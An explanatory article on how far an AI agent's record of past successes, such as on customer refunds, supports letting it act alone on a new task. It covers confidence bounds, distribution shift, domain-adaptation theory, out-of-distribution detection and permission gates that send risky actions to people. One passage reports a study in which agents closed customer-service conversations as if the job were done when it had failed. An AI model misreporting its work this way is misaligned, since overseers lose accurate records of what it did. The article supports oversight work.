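# Estimating task similarity to decide how far an agent's reliability record transfers

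## What does a reliability record say about a task that is not in it?

Task similarity is a measure of how closely a new task resembles the tasks an AI agent has already attempted. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that operates other software to do work such as looking up an order, changing a booking or sending a payment. Whoever deploys an agent has to decide which actions it may take alone and which need a person's approval. The agent's past results are an obvious basis for that decision, but new tasks always differ somewhat from old ones, so someone has to judge whether a new task is similar enough for past success to count. Researchers have proposed ways to calculate this, including statistical bounds, detectors of unfamiliar inputs and distances between tasks. Most of these methods rely on the assumption that an agent will be similarly reliable on similar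 tasks.

Customer refunds are a useful example because companies already use agents to handle them. AWS's *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (2025) describes contact-centre software in which an agent can look up an order, process the refund and update the customer's record with no person involved. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists refund approval among the jobs that suit an agent because it involves judgement and exceptions. The guide advises that people oversee large refunds "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows", but gives no figure for how much confidence is enough.

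Suppose a shop's agent has handled 300 refund requests, all correctly. A customer then asks for a $2,000 refund on a laptop bought partly with a gift card and shipped abroad. Should the agent issue the refund on its own?

### The record and the mix behind it

An agent's *reliability record* lists the tasks it has attempted and whether each succeeded. Its accuracy depends on how success is judged. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined 9,876 runs by eight families of language models on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations in which a program checks whether the agent left the company's systems in the right state. Of the 1,730 failures, 36% were "false successes", where the agent closed the conversation as if it had done the job. Among retail failures, the share was 47%. A record based on the agents' closing messages would have put the retail success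 rate at about 88%, when the checked rate was 78%.

Medical researchers have the same worry about trials that report no harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers to ask how thorough the methods for detecting harm were before they draw conclusions from a report of none. Mistaken refunds can easily go unreported, because a customer who receives money they were not owed has no reason to complain.

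Even if every result in a record is marked correctly, the record gives only an average. An agent's *failure function* gives the probability that the agent fails on each task. It is a probability because the same agent can get the same task right on one run and wrong on the next. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures four dimensions of reliability that a single accuracy score does not show: consistency across runs, robustness, predictability and safety. Across 15 models, it found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

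If f(x) is the chance that the agent fails on task x, and p(x) is the share of the agent's tasks that are task x, then its overall failure rate is the sum of p(x) × f(x) over all tasks. So the agent's success rate can change when either the agent or the mix of tasks changes.

In the tau2-bench runs, the pooled models succeeded on 89% of telecom tasks and 78% of retail tasks. With the same agents, a company whose work was four-fifths telecom and one-fifth retail would have seen about 87% success, and a company with the opposite proportions about 80%. Retail is itself a mix of tasks. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) describes the benchmark's 114 retail tasks as covering returns, exchanges, cancellations, changes to orders, limits on payment methods, stock problems and requests that span several orders. A shop that receives mostly simple returns should expect a different success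 rate.

Reliability engineers have long worked this way. *CUBICS* (2026), which presents a method for estimating how well machine-learning components perform in safety-relevant systems, credits Musa with building reliability assessment around a numerical description of expected use. It also cites work on autonomous vehicles that lets the failure rate vary with conditions instead of using one global rate.

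*Coverage* is the extent to which new tasks resemble those in the record in the respects that affect success. It measures how informative the record is, whether the agent did well or badly. A record of 300 botched refunds would cover the next ordinary refund as well as a record of 300 correct ones.

### What 300 clean runs prove

A record with no failures looks like the best possible case, and there is a standard calculation for what it shows. Suppose the agent's true failure rate is r and the tasks are independent draws from one mix. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5% and solve:

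(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 300 this gives r = 0.99%, so the shop can say with 95% confidence that its agent fails on fewer than about one request in a hundred. The "rule of three" is a shortcut that puts the upper limit at roughly 3/n. Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, took the rule from the statistician Hanley and recommended it to surgeons reporting keyhole operations with no major injury to a blood vessel. None of the published series had recorded such an injury, and the rule gave them upper limits from 4 injuries per 1,000 operations to 12 per 100, depending on the number of patients in the series.

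Both assumptions in the calculation matter. Independence fails if, say, 200 of the 300 requests came from the recall of one faulty kettle, because the agent has solved nearly the same problem 200 times. The record then holds much less evidence than its length suggests. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) compared an assessor who assumes independence with one who doubts it. At first, they are about equally confident that the software meets its target. As the software passes more tests without a failure, the first assessor's confidence climbs towards certainty, while the most cautious confidence consistent with the second assessor's beliefs grows more slowly, peaks and eventually falls towards zero.

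The other assumption, that the next task comes from the same mix as the record, is the one a new kind of task breaks.

### When the mix changes

Suppose the agent succeeds on 99% of familiar requests, and the shop starts selling through a foreign marketplace. Now 10% of requests are of an unfamiliar kind, and the agent succeeds on only 60% of those. The overall success rate falls only to 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 60% = 95.1%, but failures rise from 10 per thousand requests to 49, and 40 of those 49 come from unfamiliar requests. To hold total failures to 2%, the shop would have to keep the unfamiliar share below about 2.6%.

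A record can also include a type of task the agent does badly and still show no failures. Suppose one past request in a hundred was for a gift-card refund, and the agent gets 40% of those wrong and everything else right. Its overall failure rate is 0.4%, so it has a 30% chance of handling 300 requests without a failure. After such a run, the shop correctly concludes that the failure rate is below 1%, but this holds only for the past mix of requests. If a holiday promotion raises gift-card refunds to one request in ten, the failure rate becomes 4%.

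A *distribution shift* is any difference between the mix of tasks in the record and the mix the agent now meets. The gift-card case is a *covariate shift*, because the mix of tasks changed and the failure function stayed the same. Covariate shift is in principle the manageable kind, because a shop whose record has enough examples of each kind of task can recompute the total under the new proportions, as with the telecom and retail figures above. The failure function also has a value for kinds of task that never appeared, but the record does not contain it, so the shop cannot recompute a total that includes them.

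A change in the failure function itself is worse than a change in the mix of tasks. If the shop replaces the agent's language model or rewrites its instructions, it has a different agent, and strictly speaking the old record describes a system that no longer exists. Changes outside the shop can have the same effect. When fraudsters learn to write requests that read exactly like honest ones, the agent starts failing on requests that look identical to those it used to handle. This counts as a change in the mix if the description of a task includes the customer's intent, and as a change in the failure function otherwise. Since the shop can't observe intent, in practice it has to treat this as a changed function, and no similarity measure computed from the text of the request will detect it.

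Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, distinguish a changed system from changed conditions in the same way, and criticise the common practice of either reusing old evidence in full or discarding it. In their example, a self-driving car with a clean winter record moves to summer driving in the same city. Summer has fewer adverse situations (9% of the total against 14%), and the assessor is 90% confident that it is no more dangerous than winter. Even though summer is probably easier, under cautious assumptions 1,000 clean winter scenarios count for only as much as about 120 clean summer ones. A shop facing an unfamiliar kind of refund usually has no grounds for similar confidence that the new task is no harder. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) likewise calls a changed mix of demands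 a major challenge for every safety argument that rests on past use.

It also matters whether the shop is judging a stream of tasks or one task. To forecast next month's losses, it needs the average failure rate over the stream, and errors in its estimates for individual requests can cancel out. An insurer likewise doesn't need to know which of its customers will die this year. The decision on the laptop depends on the value of the failure function for one task, which the agent has never attempted. The 95.1% average is a poor guide to that value, since every request in the example has either a 99% or a 60% chance of success.

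### Similar in what respect?

A natural approach is to look at past refunds that resemble the laptop request, but this requires deciding what counts as resembling it. Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970) that calling two things similar is empty until somebody specifies in what respect, since any two things share some properties but not all. Counting shared properties makes all pairs equally similar if every possible grouping of objects counts as a property, because every pair in a world of n objects then shares exactly 2ⁿ⁻² of them. Counting only the important properties requires specifying a purpose, because importance changes with the purpose. At an airport check-in desk, the pilot cares about a bag's weight and its owner cares about where it is going, so they will sort the same luggage differently.

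Another of Goodman's examples is closer to the refund problem. One glass holds water, another holds hydrochloric acid, which is also colourless, and a third holds water coloured bright red with vegetable dye. The water and the acid look most alike, but for a thirsty person the water is more similar to the dyed water.

Superficial similarity can be a poor guide to whether an agent will handle a refund request correctly. If the agent's record is in English, a polite $40 request in Portuguese may look unfamiliar but be routine for the agent. The agent may instead fail on an ordinary-looking $40 request in English because the customer has already had the item refunded under another order number.

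Goodman pointed out that even when all the measurements so far lie on one straight line, any number of curves also pass through them, and wherever the next point falls, it will lie on some curve through all the earlier ones. The future will resemble the past in some way whatever happens, so assuming that it will doesn't help us predict anything. He suggested that successful prediction sets the standard for similarity more than similarity guides prediction. Psychologists have since defined similarity exactly, for instance by weighing the features two things share against the features that set them apart, with weights that depend on context. These definitions answer the charge that similarity is hopelessly vague, but to apply one to a refund agent, the shop would need weights that reflect how each feature affects failure, which is what it was trying to find out. This is why the definition of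 coverage above refers to the respects that affect success rather than to plain resemblance, which would be easier to measure but might be irrelevant.

The same difficulty appears in statistics as the *reference class problem*. John Venn raised it in 1866, and Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, gives it a modern treatment: one event belongs to several classes, and each class assigns it a different probability. Suppose that 40 of the shop's 300 past refunds were for electronics, six were for more than $1,000 and none had gone abroad. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, on drug safety, notes that the rule of three applies to subgroups of patients too, and the exact formula does the same for subgroups of refunds:

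| Class the laptop request belongs to | Clean runs in the record | Upper limit on failure rate (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| All refunds | 300 | 1% |
| Electronics | 40 | 7% |
| Over $1,000 | 6 | 39% |
| Sent abroad | 0 | none below 100% |

Each line is a correct calculation, provided the class was fixed in advance and its members can be treated as independent draws. The broad class provides plenty of evidence, but its relevance is doubtful. Narrowing the class makes the evidence more relevant but leaves hardly any of it, and a class of requests identical to this one in every way would be empty.

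When a record contains failures, different ways of grouping past tasks can give conflicting estimates for a new one. The agent might have succeeded on 99% of requests from long-standing customers and 85% of requests involving gift cards, and the laptop buyer could be a long-standing customer with a gift card. If no past request combined the two, the record gives no reason to prefer either figure. If the two groupings give different estimates for many requests, the shop can eventually use the outcomes to tell which grouping was wrong. It can't do this for a single request that it must decide on today.

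### When the agent may act alone

A *permission gate* is a rule for allowing an agent's action, blocking it, or referring it to a person. The simplest defensible rule allows the action when the probability of failure times the cost of failure is below the cost of review. If a wrong refund costs the shop $2,000 and a review costs $10, the agent may act alone only when its chance of failure on that task is below 10/2,000, or 0.5%, which means it must be more than 99.5% reliable.

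Showing this with 95% confidence takes 598 runs without a failure by the clean-record formula, or about 600 by the rule of three. The shop's 300 would be too few even if the laptop request came from exactly the same mix of tasks as the record. It does not, so the gate should send the request to a person. The number of clean runs needed rises with the cost of a mistake. If a mistake costs $50, an 80% reliable agent is good enough, and 14 clean runs would show that. At $20,000 per mistake, the shop would need about 6,000.

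Using the upper confidence limit as the probability of failure is deliberately cautious. An assessor who starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely would estimate the chance of failure at 1/(n + 2) after n clean runs, and would reach the 0.5% threshold after about 200. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* warns that this starting point can be dangerously optimistic when failures are rare. The rule also assumes that the reviewer catches every error. If reviewers catch only 80%, the threshold for acting alone loosens from 0.5% to 0.625%. OpenAI's guide assesses the consequences of failure more roughly, rating each tool low, medium or high based on factors such as whether its effects are reversible and how much money is involved.

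A gate can go wrong in either direction. A *false allow* is an action the gate lets through that should have been stopped or reviewed. A *needless escalation* is an action the gate sends to a person although the agent would have handled it correctly. Take 1,000 requests from the earlier example, 900 familiar ones with 99% success and 100 unfamiliar ones with 60%, and assume that reviewers make no mistakes. Counting as false allows the failures that get through:

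| Gate | False allows | Needless escalations | Total cost if an error loses $2,000 | Total cost if an error loses $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 49 | 0 | $98,000 | $9,800 |
| Review only the unfamiliar requests | 9 | 60 | $19,000 | $2,800 |
| Review everything | 0 | 951 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

With $200 at stake, a gate that separates familiar from unfamiliar requests prevents most of the shop's losses, although more than half of its escalations are needless. With $2,000 at stake, the cheapest policy is to review everything, even with the same gate, because the agent's 99% reliability on familiar tasks falls short of the required 99.5%. Judging similarity therefore saves money when the agent meets the required reliability on familiar tasks but not on the rest. The middle row assumes that the gate sorts every request correctly.

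A shop has to plan ahead to count its own gate's errors. It will find false allows only if someone audits a sample of completed refunds, and it can recognise needless escalations only if the agent records its intended action before a person takes over.

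## What can mathematics guarantee about tasks outside the record?

An agent's failure rate is an average over tasks, so a change in the mix of tasks can change the rate by only a limited amount. For an agent that stays the same, a limit can be derived from two short arguments. Machine-learning theorists have looked for tighter limits that a company could compute from its old results and a set of ungraded new tasks. All of these limits depend on assumptions, which are hardest to check when the new tasks are unfamiliar.

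### Two limits for a fixed agent

As before, f(x) is the agent's chance of failing on task x, and p(x) is that task's share of the old mix. Let q(x) be its share of the new mix. The failure rate then changes by the sum of (q(x) − p(x)) × f(x) over all tasks. Because f(x) lies between 0 and 1, the rise is greatest if the agent always fails on the tasks that have become more common and never fails on those that have become rarer. In that case the rise equals the share of the workload that has moved from one kind of task to another. Statisticians call this share the *total variation distance* between the two mixes. It is 0 when the mixes are identical and 1 when they have no task in common. The same reasoning limits a fall, so:

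change in failure rate ≤ total variation distance

When the shop began selling through a foreign marketplace, a tenth of its requests were of a new kind. The distance was therefore 0.1, so the failure rate could rise by at most 10 points, from 1% to 11%. It rose to only 4.9% because the agent handled 60% of the new requests correctly. The bound is higher because it must hold even if the agent fails all of them.

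This limit needs no assumption about the agent, but it is useless for the laptop refund. A mix of just one request, absent from the record, is at distance 1 from the old mix, so the limit allows any failure rate. The distance is also hard to measure. Customers write in their own words, so hardly any two requests are identical, and two ordinary months would look completely different when compared request by request. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a similar bound for classifiers and then set it aside, partly because nobody can estimate this kind of distance accurately from a finite sample of arbitrary data.

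To get any further with an unseen task, one has to assume that the failure function does not jump. Suppose the shop has some measure d(x, y) of the distance between two tasks, and that the agent's chance of failure changes by at most L for each unit of distance:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × d(x, y)

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. It formalizes the idea that an agent is similarly reliable on similar tasks, and L sets how much its reliability can differ for a given difference between tasks.

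The condition leads to a second limit. Match the old mix to the new one by pairing old tasks with new tasks, splitting shares where necessary, until both mixes are used up. Within each pair the chances of failure differ by at most L times the distance, so the two failure rates differ by at most L times the average distance over the pairs. This is true of every way of pairing, including the one with the smallest average distance. That smallest average is the *Wasserstein distance*, also known as the earth mover's distance because it measures how far one would have to shift a heap of soil to turn it into another heap. So:

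change in failure rate ≤ L × Wasserstein distance

If L is 0.5 and the mixes are 0.1 apart, the failure rate changes by at most 5 percentage points. An agent that fails on 1% of the old tasks would then fail on at most 6% of the new ones.

Unlike the limit based on total variation, this one still works for a single new task. The Wasserstein distance is then the average distance from the old tasks to the new one. But the limit may not help the shop much. The laptop refund needs a chance of failure below 0.5%, so even if the agent never failed on the old mix, an L of 0.5 would require the laptop request to be less than 0.01 away from the old tasks on average.

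The bigger difficulty is finding L, because a record can give a lower limit for it but not an upper one. Suppose refunds above $500 need a manager's code, which the agent usually leaves out. Requests for $499 and $501 might be 0.001 apart, and if the chance of failure jumps from 1% to 61% between them, L is at least 600. At a distance of 0.1, the bound would then allow the failure rate to change by 60, but a failure rate can't change by more than 1, so the bound rules nothing out. A record with no refunds above $500 would not show the jump at all. The measure of distance matters too. If it ignores whatever makes the agent fail, two tasks can be at distance zero and have different chances of failure, and then no value of L satisfies the condition. Choosing a better measure means answering Goodman's question, "similar in what respect?", and the algebra doesn't help with that.

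### A bound for a class of decision rules

Ben-David and colleagues avoid L by limiting the kinds of decision rule under consideration. Their theory is about classifiers, programs that sort each input into one of two groups, and a refund agent fits if one looks only at whether it approves or refuses each request. A typical case is a spam filter trained on one group's email and then given to a new user. The theory calls the old setting the source and the new one the target. Leaving out an allowance for sample size, the main result is:

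target error ≤ source error + ½ × HΔH-divergence + λ

The source error is the classifier's error rate on old tasks, which the record supplies.

H is the class of rules being considered, for example all linear classifiers, which add up weighted features of the input and compare the total with a threshold. The *HΔH-divergence* is twice the largest gap, for any pair of rules in H, between how often the two rules disagree on old tasks and how often they disagree on new ones. It measures how different the two sets of tasks are, but counts only the differences that could matter to rules in H. Computing it does not require the correct answers to the tasks.

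The last term, *λ*, is the lowest joint error of any single rule in H, where joint error is the rule's error rate on old tasks plus its error rate on new tasks. It is small when one rule would do well in both settings.

The bound comes from adding three inequalities. On new tasks, the classifier's error rate is at most the best joint rule's error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. By the definition of the divergence, this disagreement rate exceeds their disagreement rate on old tasks by at most half the divergence. On old tasks, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their error rates.

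λ is where the bound allows for a change in the right answers. Suppose a fifth of the requests look exactly alike at home and abroad, but foreign consumer law requires the opposite decision on them. Any rule will get each of these wrong in one place or the other, so λ is at least 0.2. The shop would see nothing unusual in the requests themselves.

Estimating λ requires correct answers for new tasks. In their experiments on product reviews, Ben-David and colleagues reasonably treat λ as negligible because words of praise are much the same for books and kitchenware. They also concede that anyone with enough labeled target data to estimate λ would not need to adapt a classifier from elsewhere. Sixteen years later, Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proves a sharper bound in which the source error disappears for classifiers trained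 in a particular way. The bound still includes λ, which he notes is unavoidable in the worst case. He also warns against reweighting old data to resemble the new data, because this shrinks the measured divergence but can increase λ by any amount without anyone noticing.

Other measures of distance have mostly not removed the problem. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) tabulates about two dozen groups of such results and marks around two-thirds as containing a term that cannot be estimated, including all four that use a Wasserstein distance.

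The bound also covers only classifiers that belong to H, and an agent built on a large language model doesn't belong to any simple class. Enlarging H to include the agent makes the divergence larger, because H then contains more pairs of rules that can give different answers. It also increases the allowance for sample size, which is already large for simple rules. The product-review experiments used linear classifiers with 1,600 features and between 5,000 and 6,000 unmarked reviews of each type of product. With 5,000 reviews of each type, the allowance is about 9.7, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing the allowance to 0.1 would take roughly 100 million reviews of each type.

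### Telling old tasks from new ones

Nobody can search through every pair of rules, so researchers estimate the divergence by training a classifier to tell the old tasks, labeled 0, from the new tasks, labeled 1. If it does no better than guessing, the two sets are similar as far as that kind of classifier can detect. The estimate, usually called the *proxy distance*, is 2 × (1 − 2e), where e is the classifier's error rate on equal numbers of old and new tasks. It runs from 0 for guessing to 2 for perfect separation.

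Suppose the shop's agent has a 2% error rate on old requests, and a classifier separates old requests from new ones with 90% accuracy. The proxy distance is 2 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.6. Adding half of that to the 2% error rate gives a bound of 0.82 + λ on the agent's error on new requests. The table gives the same calculation for other accuracies.

| Accuracy at telling old from new | Proxy distance | Bound on new error, with 2% old error |
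|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0 | 0.02 + λ |
| 54% | 0.16 | 0.10 + λ |
| 60% | 0.4 | 0.22 + λ |
| 75% | 1.0 | 0.52 + λ |
| 90% | 1.6 | 0.82 + λ |
| 99% | 1.96 | 1.00 + λ |

Even with λ at zero, the bound stays at 10% only if the classifier is barely better than a coin toss. Real changes in a business are rarely that subtle. Requests from the foreign marketplace would probably mention another currency, which is enough for the classifier to identify them almost perfectly. The bound would then be close to 1, even if the agent handled currencies without difficulty.

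In *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues trained a program on Wall Street Journal text to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, then ran it on abstracts of biomedical papers. With the program's full set of features, the proxy distance between the two kinds of text was 1.796, which allows an error rate of about 90% before λ is added, but the actual error rate was 25.3%.

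The same experiment shows that a small distance alone does not guarantee a low error rate. When the researchers compressed the features at random, the distance fell to 0.223 because the compression had destroyed most of what distinguished financial from biomedical text. It had also destroyed what distinguished nouns from verbs, so the error rate rose to 56.1%. A compression designed to preserve useful features had almost the same distance, 0.211, but an error rate of 21.6%. The source-error term explains the difference, since the randomly compressed program already did badly on financial text.

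A guarantee also needs a figure at least as large as the true divergence, but any error in the proxy makes it too small, because a trained classifier can miss differences that a better one would find. Redko and colleagues illustrate this with two intermingled sets of points that a linear classifier fails to separate but a more flexible one separates fairly well, so the same data yield quite different distances. The figure of 0.82 + λ is therefore an estimate of the bound, and the true bound may be higher.

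The proxy may still be useful as an indicator. In the product-review experiments, sources further from the target by this measure produced higher error on it. A loose bound doesn't settle whether distances between an agent's tasks track its failures, which is an empirical question.

### Why unmarked tasks cannot reveal accuracy

No calculation can, in general, work out an agent's accuracy on new tasks from its marked record and a large sample of unmarked new tasks. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that this holds even with perfect knowledge of the old tasks, their correct answers and the mix of new tasks. Without further assumptions, the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier can be determined only if the available information fixes how likely each answer is to be correct on each new task, so estimating accuracy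 is as hard as finding the best possible classifier.

To see why, imagine two worlds with the same record and the same new requests. The agent's decisions on the new requests are all right in one world and all wrong in the other. The data are identical, so any method must produce the same estimate in both, and that estimate will be badly off in at least one.

Less extreme cases cause trouble too. Suppose 10% of a shop's refund requests are fraudulent and its agent approves every request, so its error rate is 10%. The word "urgent" appears in 60% of the fraudulent requests and 10% of the honest ones, or 15% of all requests. The next month it appears in 30%, and two explanations fit the shop's data equally well. One is that people have started to write differently, but requests with and without the word are each as likely to be fraudulent as before. The agent's error rate is then about 15%.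 The other is that honest and dishonest customers write as they always did, but a larger share of customers are dishonest. In that case 40% of requests are fraudulent, so the error rate is 40%.

Under covariate shift, the inputs change while the relation between inputs and right answers stays the same. Under *label shift*, the proportions of the right answers change while the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before. Garg and colleagues show that either assumption is enough to identify the accuracy on new tasks, but they also construct an example in which any method that is correct under one is wrong under the other. Their result for covariate shift also requires that every kind of new task already occurs among the old ones, which is not true of a truly unfamiliar task.

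*A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (Kouw and Loog, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion about methods that adapt a classifier to new data. Each guarantee it covers depends on a condition that the user has to assume without being able to verify, so every method fails on some problem.

Garg and colleagues nevertheless propose an estimator, which uses the model's confidence in its own answers. If the model got 4% of old tasks wrong, they set a confidence threshold that 4% of old tasks fall below. If 15% of new tasks fall below that threshold, they predict an error rate of 15%. In tests across many datasets, their estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. They acknowledge that, by their own theorem, the estimator must fail on some kinds of shift between old and new tasks.

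### Searching for a damaging explanation

The impossibility result allows for any pattern of right answers. One reply is that real right answers are not chosen to make the classifier fail. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, use this assumption to bound a classifier's error on new data. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the original on old data and disagree with it on new data. The *disagreement discrepancy* is the rate of disagreement on new data minus the rate on old data.

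The critic stands for a possible truth. If its answers were the correct ones, the original classifier would look accurate on the old data and inaccurate on the new. The method assumes that the actual truth is no more damaging than the worst critic the training finds. It follows that:

new error ≤ old error + disagreement discrepancy + allowance for sample size

Critics come from a simple class, usually linear functions of the original network's features or scores. If every critic in this class that fits the old data also mostly agrees with the classifier on the new data, the classifier is probably accurate there.

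This calculation is much less demanding than the HΔH-divergence, which has to cover every pair of rules in a class. Rosenfeld and Garg give the example of sorting circles from squares when the old and new shapes are in different parts of the picture. A simple rule separates old from new perfectly, so the HΔH bound allows 100% error. But the critic is a straight line that also has to sort the old shapes correctly, so it can disagree with the classifier on only about half the new ones, which gives their bound of about 50%.

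They tested the method on 11 image collections, including everyday objects, satellite photographs and medical slides. The table gives results for networks trained in ordinary ways.

| Method | Average gap between predicted and true error, in points | Cases where true error was no higher than predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12% |
| Difference of confidences | 10.5 | 17% |
| Confidence threshold (Garg and colleagues) | 6.7 | 30% |
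| Confidence optimal transport | 6.9 | 26% |
| Disagreement discrepancy, full features | 28.1 | 100% |
| Disagreement discrepancy, output scores | 15.0 | 99% |
| The same without the sample-size allowance | 8.3 | 76% |

The competing confidence-based methods gave closer estimates on average, but they were too optimistic in 70% to 88% of cases, compared with about half for an unbiased estimate. Their optimism grew with the true error, so they were worst under large shifts. This is a problem for a permission gate, because a false allow becomes most likely when the new tasks are hardest. Rosenfeld and Garg tried adding a safety margin to these methods, tuned on all but one of the datasets. On the dataset left out, the adjusted estimates fell somewhat short of the intended safety level and had a higher average error than the disagreement method.

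The method is known to be less reliable on networks whose training deliberately makes old and new data look alike inside the network, because this hides the differences that a critic needs. On these networks, the bound based on output scores held in only 75% of cases. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, found a different flaw that makes the bound looser than necessary. Where old and new data overlap, the critic is trained to agree and disagree at once. They assume that disagreement in the overlap should be no higher on new data than on old, and report better estimates that remain valid.

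It is hard to decide how far to trust the central assumption. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that, apart from sampling error, it is equivalent to the bound itself, so the evidence for it is that the bound has held in tests on image classifiers. To rely on it for refunds, the shop would have to believe that refund requests resemble image benchmarks in the relevant way. The method also requires one answer from a fixed list and access to the network's scores or internal features, but an agent's run is a series of actions, and companies that rent a model often have no access to its internals.

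### Refusing to certify

Another line of research lets an algorithm decline to produce a classifier. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) introduced a framework of the same name, in which an algorithm receives labeled old data and unlabeled new data and outputs either a classifier or "reject". With high probability, any classifier it outputs must have low error on the new data, and it must not reject when the old and new inputs come from the same distribution. The second condition rules out an algorithm that rejects everything.

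Their most general method computes the average of each feature in the new data, then the average of each product of two features, and so on up to products of k features. It rejects the new data if any of these averages is far from its value in the old mix. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the old data and uses that as the classifier. The polynomial's accuracy carries over because the squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so its average hardly changes when the averages of the products match. The method works for linear rules, small decision trees and some logical formulas. It makes no assumption about the new inputs, but the old inputs must follow a convenient distribution such as the bell curve.

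λ comes back here too. When no rule in the class is perfect on both sets of data, the guaranteed error is a multiple of λ plus a small constant, and Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the dependence on λ. An algorithm can detect that the requests have changed, but when the right answers have changed and the requests have not, it has nothing to detect.

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to neural networks that predict a number, with milder conditions on the old data. The running time grows only polynomially for a network with one hidden layer of a standard type, if the old inputs are bounded in size and meet a further technical condition. For more general networks, the running time is exponential, and the exponent contains a factor that doubles with every added layer. Large language models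 have dozens of layers. In addition, the algorithms certify only networks they train themselves, not existing agents.

The freedom to reject also limits how useful the guarantee is. An algorithm must accept when old and new inputs come from the same mix, but it may reject any other change every time, even a harmless one such as a new currency. A gate built on it would be safe but could send every request in a new currency to a person.

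### A sample of new tasks, or just one

All the methods that use unmarked data need a sample of new tasks, and the shop has only one laptop request. In Rosenfeld and Garg's bound, the allowance for sample size with n old tasks, m new ones and 95% confidence works out as the square root of 3 × (1/(2m) + 2/n). For the shop's 300 old requests and one new one, the allowance is about 1.2, so the bound exceeds 100% even before anyone trains a critic. With 300 new requests, the allowance is still 16 percentage points. To bring the bound down to the 0.5% needed for the laptop refund, the shop would need about 300,000 old requests and as many new ones, and the critic would have to find no disagreement.

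A shop that has collected a batch of new requests can take the simpler route of paying someone to mark a random selection of them. By the clean-record formula from the previous section, 59 checked requests without a failure put the failure rate on the new mix below 5%, and 598 put it below 0.5%. At $10 a review, the checks cost $590 or $5,980, and they require no assumption about λ, critics or the shape of the data. Methods that avoid marking make more sense where correct answers are expensive or slow to obtain, as they may be in medicine.

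Even a valid certificate for the new mix covers only an average, so it doesn't establish how risky the laptop refund is. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, come closer to what a gate needs. They prove that, without assumptions about the distribution of the old data, any efficient algorithm that accepts or rejects a whole batch can be converted into one that accepts or rejects individual inputs. The construction divides the inputs into regions and rejects inputs in regions where new tasks are common and old ones are rare.

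The resulting rule rejects few of the old tasks, and only a small share of new tasks are both accepted and misclassified. But building the rule still requires a sample of the new mix, and its guarantee is an average over that mix. The equivalence also implies that, without assumptions about the old data, even linear rules are as computationally hard to learn in this setting as a problem that learning theorists have struggled with for decades. The paper shows how to avoid this difficulty for linear rules if the algorithm can ask for the correct answers to inputs it chooses before it sees the new data. A shop could do something similar by inventing difficult refund requests and having staff decide them, which would at least add unusual cases to the record before a customer sends one.

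Of these results, only the Lipschitz bound puts an upper limit on the agent's chance of failure on the laptop request itself. It requires a distance that reflects what makes the agent fail, and a value of L that holds between the tasks in the record and tasks on which the agent has never been tested.

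## Can a detector tell that a single task is unlike the record?

*Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection* works on single inputs, such as the laptop request, unlike most of the methods in the previous section. A program scores each input by how much it differs from the examples already seen, and flags it if the score is too high. Researchers developed most of these scores for image classifiers and later adapted them to language models. A permission gate could send every flagged request to a person. This helps only if the score picks out unfamiliar requests and those are the requests the agent gets wrong.

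### Three ways to score an input

The simplest score is the *maximum softmax probability*, which is the highest probability a classifier gives to any answer. The detector treats a low value as a sign of an unfamiliar input. The classifier computes a number for each possible answer, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities by raising e to each of them and dividing each result by the total. If a network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs computes 4 for dog and 1 for cat, the probability of dog is e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹), or 95%. The score can miss unfamiliar inputs because the probabilities always add up to 1 over the known answers. Given a photograph of an aeroplane, the network still has to divide the probability between cat and dog, and it can give dog 95%.

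*Mahalanobis distance* uses the network's internal numbers instead of its answer. Before it produces an answer, a network converts the input into a long list of numbers called features. The detector stores the average features μ of each known class, along with a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. For a new input with features z, it computes

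distance² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

for every class and keeps the smallest result. The matrix makes a difference count for more in directions where the known examples hardly vary. Suppose the shop uses just two features, the price of an order and its shipping fee, which have a correlation of 0.9. A request with both figures two standard deviations above average has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1. If the price is two standard deviations above average and the fee two below, the distance is 8.9. The two requests are equally far from the average in a straight line, but only the second breaks the usual pattern.

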